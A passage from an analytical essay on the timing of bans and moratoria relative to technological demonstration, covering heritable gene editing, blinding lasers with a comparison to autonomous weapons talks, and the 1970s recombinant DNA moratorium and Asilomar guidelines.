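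On December 30, 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). Two colleagues received shorter terms. The team had falsified regulatory paperwork, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientist Behind First CRISPR-Modified Babies Sentenced to Three Years in Prison*. China had no statute against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so the court convicted him of illegal medical practice, under an article of the criminal law on treating patients without a license.

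### What changed after the births

In their closing statement in Hong Kong, the summit's organizers again called clinical use irresponsible, but they also said that the time had come to define a "translational pathway" toward clinical trials. To some scientists that sounded like encouragement. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and 15 others called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They wanted governments to promise to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead with a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad agreement at home. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

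The disagreement was mainly about the word "moratorium." Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, did not sign the call for one. She preferred strict rules with a route to responsible use, and thought a moratorium had no clear end. Baltimore said the summit organizers had deliberately avoided the word because it suggested firm rules that would be hard to revise. Lander's group had tried to meet that concern by setting a time limit. Their scheme was also voluntary, which was a more practical problem because He Jiankui had already ignored rules that formally applied to him.

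China made the largest legal change. In May 2020 its legislature added an article on research with human genes and embryos to the civil code. In December it amended the criminal law to ban implanting an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases. Zou and colleagues find the ethical guidelines of July 2024 softer in tone. The guidelines still forbid clinical research on heritable editing, but they include conditions for considering it later, which closely follow the 2015 summit statement.

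The World Health Organization published a governance framework in July 2021. Its advisers recommended a registry of trials and a confidential way to report suspicious research, but governments don't have to adopt either. Confidential reporting might have helped the scientists who had kept quiet about He Jiankui's plans.

| Restriction | Date | Whom it binds | Lag from precursor result (April 2015) | Lag from full demonstration (announced November 2018) |
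|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | April 1997 | countries that ratify it | −18 years | about −22 years |
| Chinese clinic standards and stem cell guidelines | 2003 | Chinese clinics and scientists, without criminal penalties | about −12 years | about −15 years |
| Summit statement | December 2015 | nobody | about 8 months | about −3 years |
| US budget rider | December 2015 | the FDA, and so anyone planning a US trial | 8 months | about −3 years |
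| China's criminal law amendment | December 2020 | anyone in China | almost 6 years | about 2 years |
| WHO framework | July 2021 | nobody | about 6 years | almost 3 years |

The 1997 and 2003 rules came before even the precursor result. The two 2015 rules came soon after it, much as Clinton's funding directive came soon after Dolly. China made heritable editing a crime only after the full demonstration.

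Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues surveyed 106 countries for *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) and found relevant policies in 96. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* reports that 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none permitted it. The center campaigns against heritable editing and its staff worked on the survey, but Zou and colleagues also report that no country allows it. Eleven countries, including China, Britain and the United States, did allow scientists to edit embryos for laboratory research, and 56 had no clear policy on this.

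Most of these prohibitions remain in place, although some of the language has loosened. In June 2021 the Council of Europe's bioethics committee reviewed Article 13 and decided that the conditions for changing it "were not met," according to the Center for Genetics and Society. A month earlier, the International Society for Stem Cell Research had moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted." In May 2024 South Africa's health department issued guidelines that Zou and colleagues find more encouraging than those of other countries.

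### Companies that want to edit embryos

Until 2025, those pressing for heritable editing were mostly individual scientists. That summer Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, announced a company called Manhattan Project, the first to say publicly that it planned to work toward gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, in New York. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported in September that Origin hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has funded a competitor, Preventive. Bootstrap Bio has made raising intelligence part of its sales pitch, although many genes influence intelligence and experts doubt that editing could raise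 it much.

The technology has improved since 2018. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Moran reported in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* that scientists at Columbia University had used it in human embryos without the chromosome damage that ordinary CRISPR can cause. Mosaicism is still a serious problem. People disagree about how long the remaining work will take. One entrepreneur told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, guessed three to five years. Three scientific and industry bodies thought that understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade."

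Those three bodies called for a ten-year global moratorium in May 2025, describing heritable editing as too risky and too ethically fraught for clinical use (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call that November, after news reports about the companies. Smith and Hunt (2026) made the case again in August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, adding that few patients need the procedure. The call has no legal force, as BioNews points out in *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*. Some of the companies behind it sell treatments for somatic cells and have a commercial reason to want a halt, since another scandal over edited babies could damage their business too, though this doesn't weaken their doubts about safety.

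In the United States, the budget rider still restricts the companies. Undark reported in April 2026 that Congress had renewed it every year for about a decade, and that Tie's first company had campaigned to revise it. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use treatments the FDA has not approved. Nobody has tested whether such a law could cover an embryo. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses patents on base editing, also forbids its licensees to use the technique for human germline modification.

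Other companies have considered working abroad. Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, and Bootstrap Bio has talked of testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. In 2015 the New York fertility doctor John Zhang had already gone to Mexico to transfer an embryo containing a third person's mitochondrial DNA, which American regulators had not allowed.

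### Did the early rules fail?

He Jiankui broke a pre-emptive rule after three years of international statements that scientists should wait, but this does not show that such rules are useless. Of the four restrictions in force before November 2018, only China's could have stopped him. The Oviedo Convention did not cover China, the American rider did not apply there, and the summit statement was not binding. His team falsified documents to get past the Chinese system, which suggests that the rules were an obstacle, but one that a determined scientist could get around at little legal risk. No edited child is known to have been born in the United States or in a country that had ratified Oviedo.

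The Chinese rules failed because they were weak, but it is less clear that they were weak because they were early. The German parliament attached a prison term to germline editing in 1990, when nobody could do it with any precision. China could have done the same in 2003 but did so only after it had been embarrassed internationally. The German law shows that governments can write serious penalties before a full demonstration, but China's delay is some evidence that they find it easier afterward.

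One could also argue that the rules have held. He Jiankui went to prison, and in the eight years since his announcement nobody is known to have produced an edited child outside his trial. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he did not get permission and has not done it. In Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*, Wei Wensheng, a gene-editing researcher at Peking University, called the prison sentences "definitely a deterrent" within China. Their effect on He Jiankui himself is less certain, since Stein (2025) reported that he had gone "from repentant to defiant" after his release and was promising to resume work on gene-edited babies.

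It is hard to know how much of this restraint is due to the rules. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge know of no further attempts, but they are reluctant to credit the summit statements and admit that nobody can monitor the whole world. He Jiankui was found out partly because he wanted to be famous, and a clinic that wanted secrecy would be much harder to detect. Medical demand has also been low, which may help explain the restraint, as with cloning. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can use IVF and choose an embryo without the disease. A 2019 analysis cited by Undark estimated that editing could benefit fewer than a dozen American births a year, those in which every embryo would otherwise inherit the disorder.

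Whether the rules worked also depends on their purpose. One offender and three children in eight years is a good record if the rules were meant to keep heritable editing from becoming an ordinary service at fertility clinics. But if they were meant to prevent anyone from ever being born with edited genes, they failed the first time someone with the necessary skills seriously tried to break them.

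The companies are now a better test than the years before 2018, because they have money, improving tools and target customers. So far their behavior supports the view that laws with real force constrain people. Tie's first company lobbied to change the American rider, and the others have discussed going abroad, instead of ignoring it. Their interest in Honduras and the Emirates also supports Aguirre's argument that developers can get around a local prohibition by moving. As of late 2026, though, no company is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo anywhere.

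## Banned after prototypes, before use in war: blinding lasers

Governments banned blinding lasers only after several armies had built working weapons, whereas legislators first banned human cloning and heritable gene editing before anyone could do either. In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna adopted Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that limits weapons thought to be especially cruel or indiscriminate. The protocol, which campaigners often call a pre-emptive ban, was pre-emptive only in the sense that it came before blinding lasers were used in war.

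### How a laser blinds

The eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny point on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, making the beam about 100,000 times more intense. The beam burns the retina or bursts blood vessels, and doctors cannot reverse the damage. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more light.

Anyone drafting a ban on blinding lasers had to separate weapons from tools that produce much the same beam. Armies already used lasers to measure the distance to a target or to mark it for a guided weapon, and these can also blind people. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) describes a 19-year-old German who saw a red flash while watching an American tank on maneuvers from about 25 meters away and lost some of the vision in both eyes. A dazzler, which is meant to overwhelm the eye only briefly, can also blind someone at close range.

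### What existed before the ban

In the early 1980s the British navy put a device called the Laser Dazzle Sight on some of its ships. It reportedly disturbed the vision of pilots attacking a ship in the Falklands War of 1982. In 1995 the defense secretary told Parliament only that Britain had looked into temporary dazzle in 1983 and had stopped after testing one system. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, counts the British device as the only blinding laser that anyone had deployed. Its stated purpose was to dazzle, however, so it counts here as a precursor to a weapon meant to blind.

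By 1995 the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons, by some estimates, and had at least five in prototype form. It sent two of them, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them. A third, the Laser Countermeasure System, was mounted on an M16 rifle. The Army described it as a weapon against enemy sights and sensors, but also said it could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet. On August 31, 1995, the Army's contractor received $16.8 million to build fifty prototypes, the first step in a plan to buy about 2,500.

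The Chinese manufacturer Norinco was more open about its purpose. At an arms fair in the Philippines in spring 1995, it offered the ZM-87, a 73-pound laser on a tripod. The sales leaflet listed one of its main applications as "to injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and Norinco gave its range against the naked eye as two to three kilometers.

These devices demonstrated the technology. Nobody had tested them on people, but laser accidents left little doubt about what they would do. One study counted 180 accidental laser eye injuries in the United States between 1964 and 1994. More than 90 percent of the victims lost some visual function, in most cases permanently.

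The date of first use is much less certain. During the Gulf War, an American soldier was looking through a rangefinder when he saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight in his left eye. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. But the flash could also have come from an Iraqi rangefinder. American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, and considered it possible that troops had aimed tank rangefinders at people to blind them. If so, soldiers had used lasers to blind people years before the ban, though those lasers were not built for that purpose.

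| Event | Date | Lag to Protocol IV (October 1995) |
|---|---|---|
| British dazzler on warships (precursor result) | early 1980s | more than a decade |
| American prototypes sent to the Gulf War, unused (full demonstration, at the latest) | 1991 | more than 4 years |
| ZM-87 offered for sale | spring 1995 | about 5 months |
| Contract for fifty American rifle-mounted lasers | August 1995 | 6 weeks |
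| Confirmed use in war of a laser built to blind (first use) | none | negative, no figure yet |

Working blinding lasers existed at least four years before Protocol IV, so the ban was not strictly pre-emptive, but it did come before mass production and before any confirmed attack with a purpose-built weapon. When it took effect, the ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet deployed on the battlefield, according to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). But the 1868 ban covered exploding bullets, which Human Rights Watch says governments were already using by then. The ICRC's claim also omits the Hague declarations of 1899, one of which prohibited poison gas shells.

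### The campaign for a ban

Sweden first proposed banning blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few governments with an interest in the weapons objected, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons.

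The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The first considered whether anyone was likely to mass-produce the weapons and whether existing law forbade their use. At the second, specialists studied what battlefield lasers do to the eye. The third compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. At the fourth, in April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries discussed the findings in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether blinding soldiers was already illegal, but most favored a new protocol.

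American military lawyers also made a legal version of the argument that blindness is better than death. They held that a laser could not cause "unnecessary suffering," which the laws of war forbid, because soldiers would fire it only at enemies they could lawfully shoot anyway. Human Rights Watch replied that soldiers would probably use the laser and then the gun, since they could not tell from a distance whether the laser had worked. It also cited studies showing that conventional weapons in earlier wars had permanently incapacitated only about one casualty in ten.

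The campaign against blinding lasers got its chance when France requested a conference in 1993 to review the CCW, mainly so that governments could tighten the rules on landmines. Sweden pressed until the agenda left room for new protocols. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers. The United States was the only country to oppose any such protocol, but the conference was likely to work by consensus, so its objection alone could have blocked one.

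That spring, Norinco put the ZM-87 on sale and the American rifle-mounted laser neared production. Doswald-Beck, who worked on the negotiations for the ICRC, thinks this news helped the campaign, because many ministries had believed that such weapons were far off or would never come. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programs, most of them little known. Senator Patrick Leahy and two congressmen had already written to the administration in support of a ban, and 51 members of Congress sent a similar letter to the Pentagon on July 31.

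On September 1, one day after the contract for the fifty prototypes, Defense Secretary William Perry reversed American policy. He prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations for a ban. Human Rights Watch suspected that he had chosen this wording to protect every existing American program. But on October 5 the Pentagon ordered the Army to cancel its rifle-mounted laser, and eight days later the conference adopted Protocol IV.

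The same conference failed to agree on landmines. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, lists the mine rules and the laser protocol as the conference's two main tasks and notes that it completed only the protocol. Armies owned landmines and had plans that depended on them, whereas almost none had a blinding laser. The contrast supports Heninger's view that preventing a weapon is easier than removing one, although mines were also more useful to most armies than lasers.

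### What Protocol IV forbids

Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision," meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively," which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. At the ICRC's urging, the negotiators added that a weapon is covered even if blinding is only one of its combat functions. Article 1 also forbids governments from transferring such weapons to anyone.

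Armies can still legally keep rangefinders, target designators, and any dazzlers not designed to blind permanently. Article 2 requires them to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when using permitted lasers. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental effect of legitimate use, "including laser systems used against optical equipment." This exemption matters most when a soldier is looking through binoculars, since the beam passes through the lenses without harming them and strikes the eye. Doswald-Beck argues that the exemption does not apply in that case because the injury is direct and deliberate. A government defending its anti-optics laser could interpret the article differently.

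Sweden had wanted a broader rule against using laser beams to damage eyesight. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers would face war crimes charges whenever a rangefinder blinded someone by accident. The final text therefore bans a type of weapon rather than blinding as a method of warfare, and leaves governments to train their soldiers to use other lasers safely.

The protocol has no verification system. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. Austria proposed that parties at least promise to consult one another about disputes, but the conference ran out of time for that too. A government can therefore build and store blinding lasers without violating the protocol, as long as it doesn't use them in war or transfer them.

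Protocol IV entered into force on July 30, 1998, six months after Hungary became the twentieth country to ratify it. By the end of April 2018 it had 109 parties, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. The two countries closest to producing the weapons in 1995, China and the United States, joined in 1998 and 2009 respectively.

Military crews still report lasers being aimed at them. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew with a laser in the South China Sea. In 2025 Britain's defense secretary said that a Russian spy ship had directed lasers at air force pilots who were tracking it. Dazzlers could explain all three incidents, and none of them took place in a war between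 the countries involved. Austria had proposed that the protocol also apply in peacetime, but the negotiators limited it to armed conflict.

### Why armies gave the weapon up

Horror at deliberate blinding, which campaigners prefer as the explanation for the ban, probably accounts for the campaign's wide support once officials believed the weapons were real. The ICRC's 1994 brochure showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and veterans' groups, doctors and organizations for the blind joined the campaign. China's delegate welcomed the ban on "an inhumane weapon." But horror does not explain the timing, because blindness was just as horrible in 1986, when most governments ignored the Swedish and Swiss proposal.

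Blinding lasers may also have been easy to give up because they offered little military advantage. Human Rights Watch interviewed people in the American programs and concluded that the lasers added little to the long-range guided weapons armies already had. A gunner could not easily tell whether he had hit anything, and anti-sensor lasers had few sensors to attack in small wars. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, so it had a reason to present the weapons as useless. But Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, also told the *Washington Post* that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. Some officers disagreed. The Army planned to buy 2,500 laser weapons, so it presumably saw some value in them, and the Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat.

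Even countries that had blinding lasers had a reason to support a ban, because they feared the weapons would spread. The ICRC predicted that a mass-produced blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, while the Army expected to pay $85,000 or more for each of its own. Reports from Japan alleged that Aum Supreme Truth, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, had planned to attack a police building with a laser. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting thought that rich countries would have the weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. The ZM-87 then showed how quickly the United States could lose its lead. When the Pentagon announced soon afterward that it was canceling its rifle-mounted laser, it said it had a chance "to stop a proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon."

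The narrow definition made the ban even easier to accept, since no army had to give up the lasers it used every day. But it cannot fully explain the restraint, because the United States also canceled a weapon that the final wording arguably allowed. Norinco appears to have withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale as well. The evidence suggests that low military value and fear that the weapons would spread did most to change American policy, while the narrow wording made agreement possible within three weeks of negotiation. A weapon that promised its owner a lasting advantage would have been a harder test of whether countries will ban a weapon before using it in war.

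### A precedent for autonomous weapons

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, founded in April 2013, modeled itself on the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, according to *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons* (2014). Of the three, only the laser campaign is a precedent for banning a weapon before its use in war, because armies had used mines and cluster munitions for decades before most countries banned them.

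Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, compares blinding lasers with fully autonomous weapons. In both cases, campaigners said that the weapons offended the public conscience, endangered civilians and would spread to terrorists and repressive governments, while governments disagreed about whether existing law was sufficient. The memorandum rejects the common objection that a ban would hold back useful technology, noting that Protocol IV did not stop armies from using lasers to guide weapons or surgeons from using them to operate on eyes. Its claim that blinding lasers "have never been produced" is overstated, because Human Rights Watch itself documented prototypes in 1995.

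Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers were one kind of weapon and would not have transformed warfare, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that might. It argues that this difference makes a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. That may be right, but it also makes a ban harder to get, because governments have more to lose by agreeing. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof called the laser protocol a poor precedent in 2015, and she has argued elsewhere that autonomous weapons are too useful, and already too common, for a ban to succeed.

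The definition is also a problem. Protocol IV identifies banned lasers by what they are designed to do to their victims, so armies could keep similar lasers built for other purposes. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the CCW's group of governmental experts, instead describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Some missile-defense systems on warships can already do this in automatic mode, so negotiators would have to decide which existing weapons to exempt.

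In 2013, CCW members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and later moved the talks to a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2021 review conference made no progress after the United States, Japan and others blocked moves toward binding rules, The Japan Times (2021) reported. In September 2026, the expert group adopted a report by consensus, its chair told a United Nations meeting. The chair said the report included elements for an agreement but left open the agreement's legal status.

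The next review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia held that existing law was enough. The campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the CCW's consensus rule let a few opponents block negotiations. In 1995 the United States had removed the same obstacle to a ban on blinding lasers by dropping its opposition three weeks before the conference.

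The 128 parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward." The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate, and Ziegler (2026) described the outcome as "minimal consensus."

Human Rights Watch's 2015 memorandum said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. By September 2026, countries were developing and using weapons that could select and attack targets without human involvement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A treaty from the new talks would therefore come after first use, whereas the laser ban came before it, at least for weapons built to blind.

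## Paused after proof of principle: recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven American scientists, several of whom had helped invent recombinant DNA technology, asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with it. These were the first restrictions on the technology, and nobody in government had asked for them. Biologists had known for 16 months how to copy recombinant DNA in living bacteria, but nobody had done the experiment that first caused alarm, which would have put DNA from a tumor virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The request therefore came after the proof of principle but before anyone had shown that the experiments were dangerous.

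### How to copy a gene in a bacterium

Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids, which copy themselves separately from the main chromosome. A biologist cuts plasmids open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA wherever it meets a particular short sequence. She cuts DNA from another organism, such as a fly or a frog, with the same enzyme. Some of these enzymes leave a short single strand at each cut end, and any two ends cut by the same enzyme will stick together. A second enzyme, ligase, seals the join. She puts the combined plasmid into a bacterium, and whenever the cell divides, both daughter cells inherit a copy.

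The usual host is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and one cell can become 100 billion in a day. Researchers seldom add more than one gene to a cell that already has thousands. Talbot made this point in 1983, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, to reassure readers that nobody was producing creatures that were half bacterium and half frog. If the bacterium can use the foreign gene, it makes the protein that the gene codes for. Drug companies came to produce human insulin this way.

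### One laboratory stops

In December 1970, Janet Mertz began her doctoral research at Stanford University under the biochemist Paul Berg, whose laboratory studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Mertz planned to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid and copy it in *E. coli*. She described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that an escaped bacterium with tumor genes could spread cancer, because *E. coli* lives in everyone's intestines and passes easily between people.

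Pollack telephoned Berg, who at first dismissed him. Mertz recalled in the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025) that Berg had asked, "who is this kook?" After talking to friends and colleagues, Berg found he could not rule out the danger. He was willing to take the risk himself but doubted he had the right to impose it on the people around him. In December 1971 he stopped the experiments. Mertz later called the halt "a little distressing," but according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025), she had also come to doubt that scientists should be developing genetic engineering at all.

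Berg's group went on joining DNA in test tubes. In October 1971 his colleague David Jackson linked SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid, making the first molecule to combine DNA from two unrelated species, and the team published the method in 1972. This was a precursor result, because nobody put the molecule into a cell. The method needed six enzymes that probably no other laboratory had. In the spring of 1972, Mertz and Ronald Davis found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves sticky ends when it cuts DNA, which reduced the number of enzymes needed to two. Mertz thought "a bright high school student" might now be able to join DNA as a science project. In early June she used the new method to make SV40 plasmids, but later destroyed them in a sterilizer instead of putting them into *E. coli*.

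Her discovery made Berg's restraint much less useful, since it applied only to his own laboratory. He also had reason to worry about ordinary accidents. In January 1973 he held a meeting at the Asilomar conference center in California on the hazards of tumor viruses, and around that time he had his staff's blood tested. Everyone had antibodies to SV40, which meant the virus had already got into their bodies, although nobody was ill.

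### The technique works

In March 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) took the step that Berg's laboratory had given up, but without a tumor virus. They joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*, which copied it. This was the proof of principle for recombinant DNA. Boyer announced it that June at the Gordon Conference, a yearly meeting on nucleic acids. Some of the younger scientists were worried, and the participants voted to send a letter to the National Academy of Sciences. In it, the conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a study.

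By October, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had copied frog DNA in *E. coli* with Cohen and Boyer. The bacteria also transcribed it into RNA, the first step toward making a protein. Yi argues that historians have paid too little attention to this experiment. If bacteria could copy and transcribe frog DNA, they could probably do the same with genes for a toxin or a tumor. The experiment also gave other laboratories a reason to want the method. Callers asked Cohen and Berg for the plasmid every day, and Berg recalled that some described "some kind of a horror experiment" whose dangers they had not considered.

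### The moratorium of 1974

The academy asked Berg to lead a committee, which met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), appeared in *Science* on July 26. The signatories included Cohen, Boyer, David Baltimore and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA, as Mertz had planned to do. The signatories also asked colleagues to think carefully before copying other animal DNA, but did not ask them to stop.

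The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and might be delaying worthwhile research. The distinction between demonstrated and undemonstrated work was less clear for bacteria than for viruses, because Cohen and his technician Annie Chang had already moved a resistance gene from *Staphylococcus* into *E. coli*, which was close to the first type of experiment.

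Time's *Doomsday* found no precedent for this kind of self-policing since 1939, when physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic data. But Leó Szilárd's 1939 appeal depended on secrecy, while Berg's committee wanted as many people as possible to read its letter. The letter does not use the word "moratorium". Commentators borrowed the term from debates over nuclear weapons, according to the zoologist Matthew Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering.

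The request had no legal force, but scientists "universally observed" it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Grace (2015) reaches the same conclusion in *The Asilomar Conference*. The field was so small that the letter's signatories knew most of the people in it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, also paid for most of the work in the United States, so scientists there who defied the letter could have lost their funding.

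This record covers only open science. In the early 1970s, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret program to apply the new genetics to weapons. One aim was to make disease bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and defectors later reported that the program had done so with plague. Nobody has shown that Soviet scientists did any of the deferred experiments during the moratorium, but their government plainly did not accept the principle behind it. Heninger points out that the government also broke its treaty promises on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on March 26, 1975, a month after the second Asilomar conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

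### Asilomar, February 1975

About 140 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975, to decide whether to end the moratorium. Baltimore said at the start that they would not discuss military uses or the genetic engineering of people. For two days the participants mostly described their experiments. They became more animated when Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, proposed "disarming" *E. coli* so that it would die outside the laboratory. Cohen objected to relying on bacteria that nobody had built yet, which he compared to waiting for the Messiah.

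The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Alexander Capron told the scientists that deciding how much risk was acceptable was an ethical judgment, and that society had to settle such questions. Roger Dworkin warned that an injured worker might win millions of dollars from the scientists and their universities. Several attendees thought this frightened the audience into agreement. The organizers wrote their proposals overnight, and nearly everyone voted for them the next day. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg were among the few who voted against.

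Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work could go ahead, with precautions in proportion to the estimated risk. Scientists would still defer experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and with toxin genes, and would avoid growing more than ten liters of any recombinant culture that could make a harmful product.

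### Walls and weakened bacteria

An NIH committee began turning these proposals into rules the day after the conference, and the agency announced its guidelines on June 23, 1976. The guidelines combined physical barriers with biological ones. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches. At P2, scientists could not pipette by mouth, and they used safety cabinets for work that threw droplets into the air. At P3, air flowed into the laboratory to keep microbes in, and all work with open containers took place in cabinets. P4 laboratories, built for the deadliest germs, had airlocks and airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, and everyone showered before leaving.

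The biological levels applied to the host. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to genetically weaken the strain so that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required them to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

The Asilomar statement matched containment to the expected risk of each experiment. It recommended only the lowest level for copying a gene from a bacterium that already swaps DNA with *E. coli* in nature, because the experiment would create nothing very new. For copying human DNA, it recommended a crippled host and a laboratory roughly equivalent to P3, because biologists suspected that tumor viruses lay hidden among the genes of mammals. The NIH was stricter, and Yi reports that cloning human insulin DNA required a P4 laboratory.

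| Restriction | Date | Whom it bound | Lag from joined molecules (October 1971) | Lag from copying in bacteria (March 1973) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg's halt | December 1971 | his own laboratory | 2 months | −15 months |
| Moratorium letter | July 1974 | nobody formally | almost 3 years | 16 months |
| Asilomar statement | February 1975 | nobody formally | over 3 years | almost 2 years |
| NIH guidelines | June 1976 | institutions with NIH money | over 4 years | over 3 years |
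| Cambridge's halt | summer 1976 | laboratories in the city | almost 5 years | over 3 years |

Nobody has demonstrated the feared capability, a laboratory bacterium that escapes and spreads cancer among people, so the restrictions all came before any demonstration of it. They also came before the full demonstration of the capability the scientists wanted, which came in 1978, when bacteria first produced human insulin.

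The NIH guidelines did not apply to private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, several of them meant to cover these companies, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Britain wrote its own rules, and in autumn 1976 a committee of the European Science Foundation recommended them for the rest of Europe, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

### Cambridge holds its own inquiry

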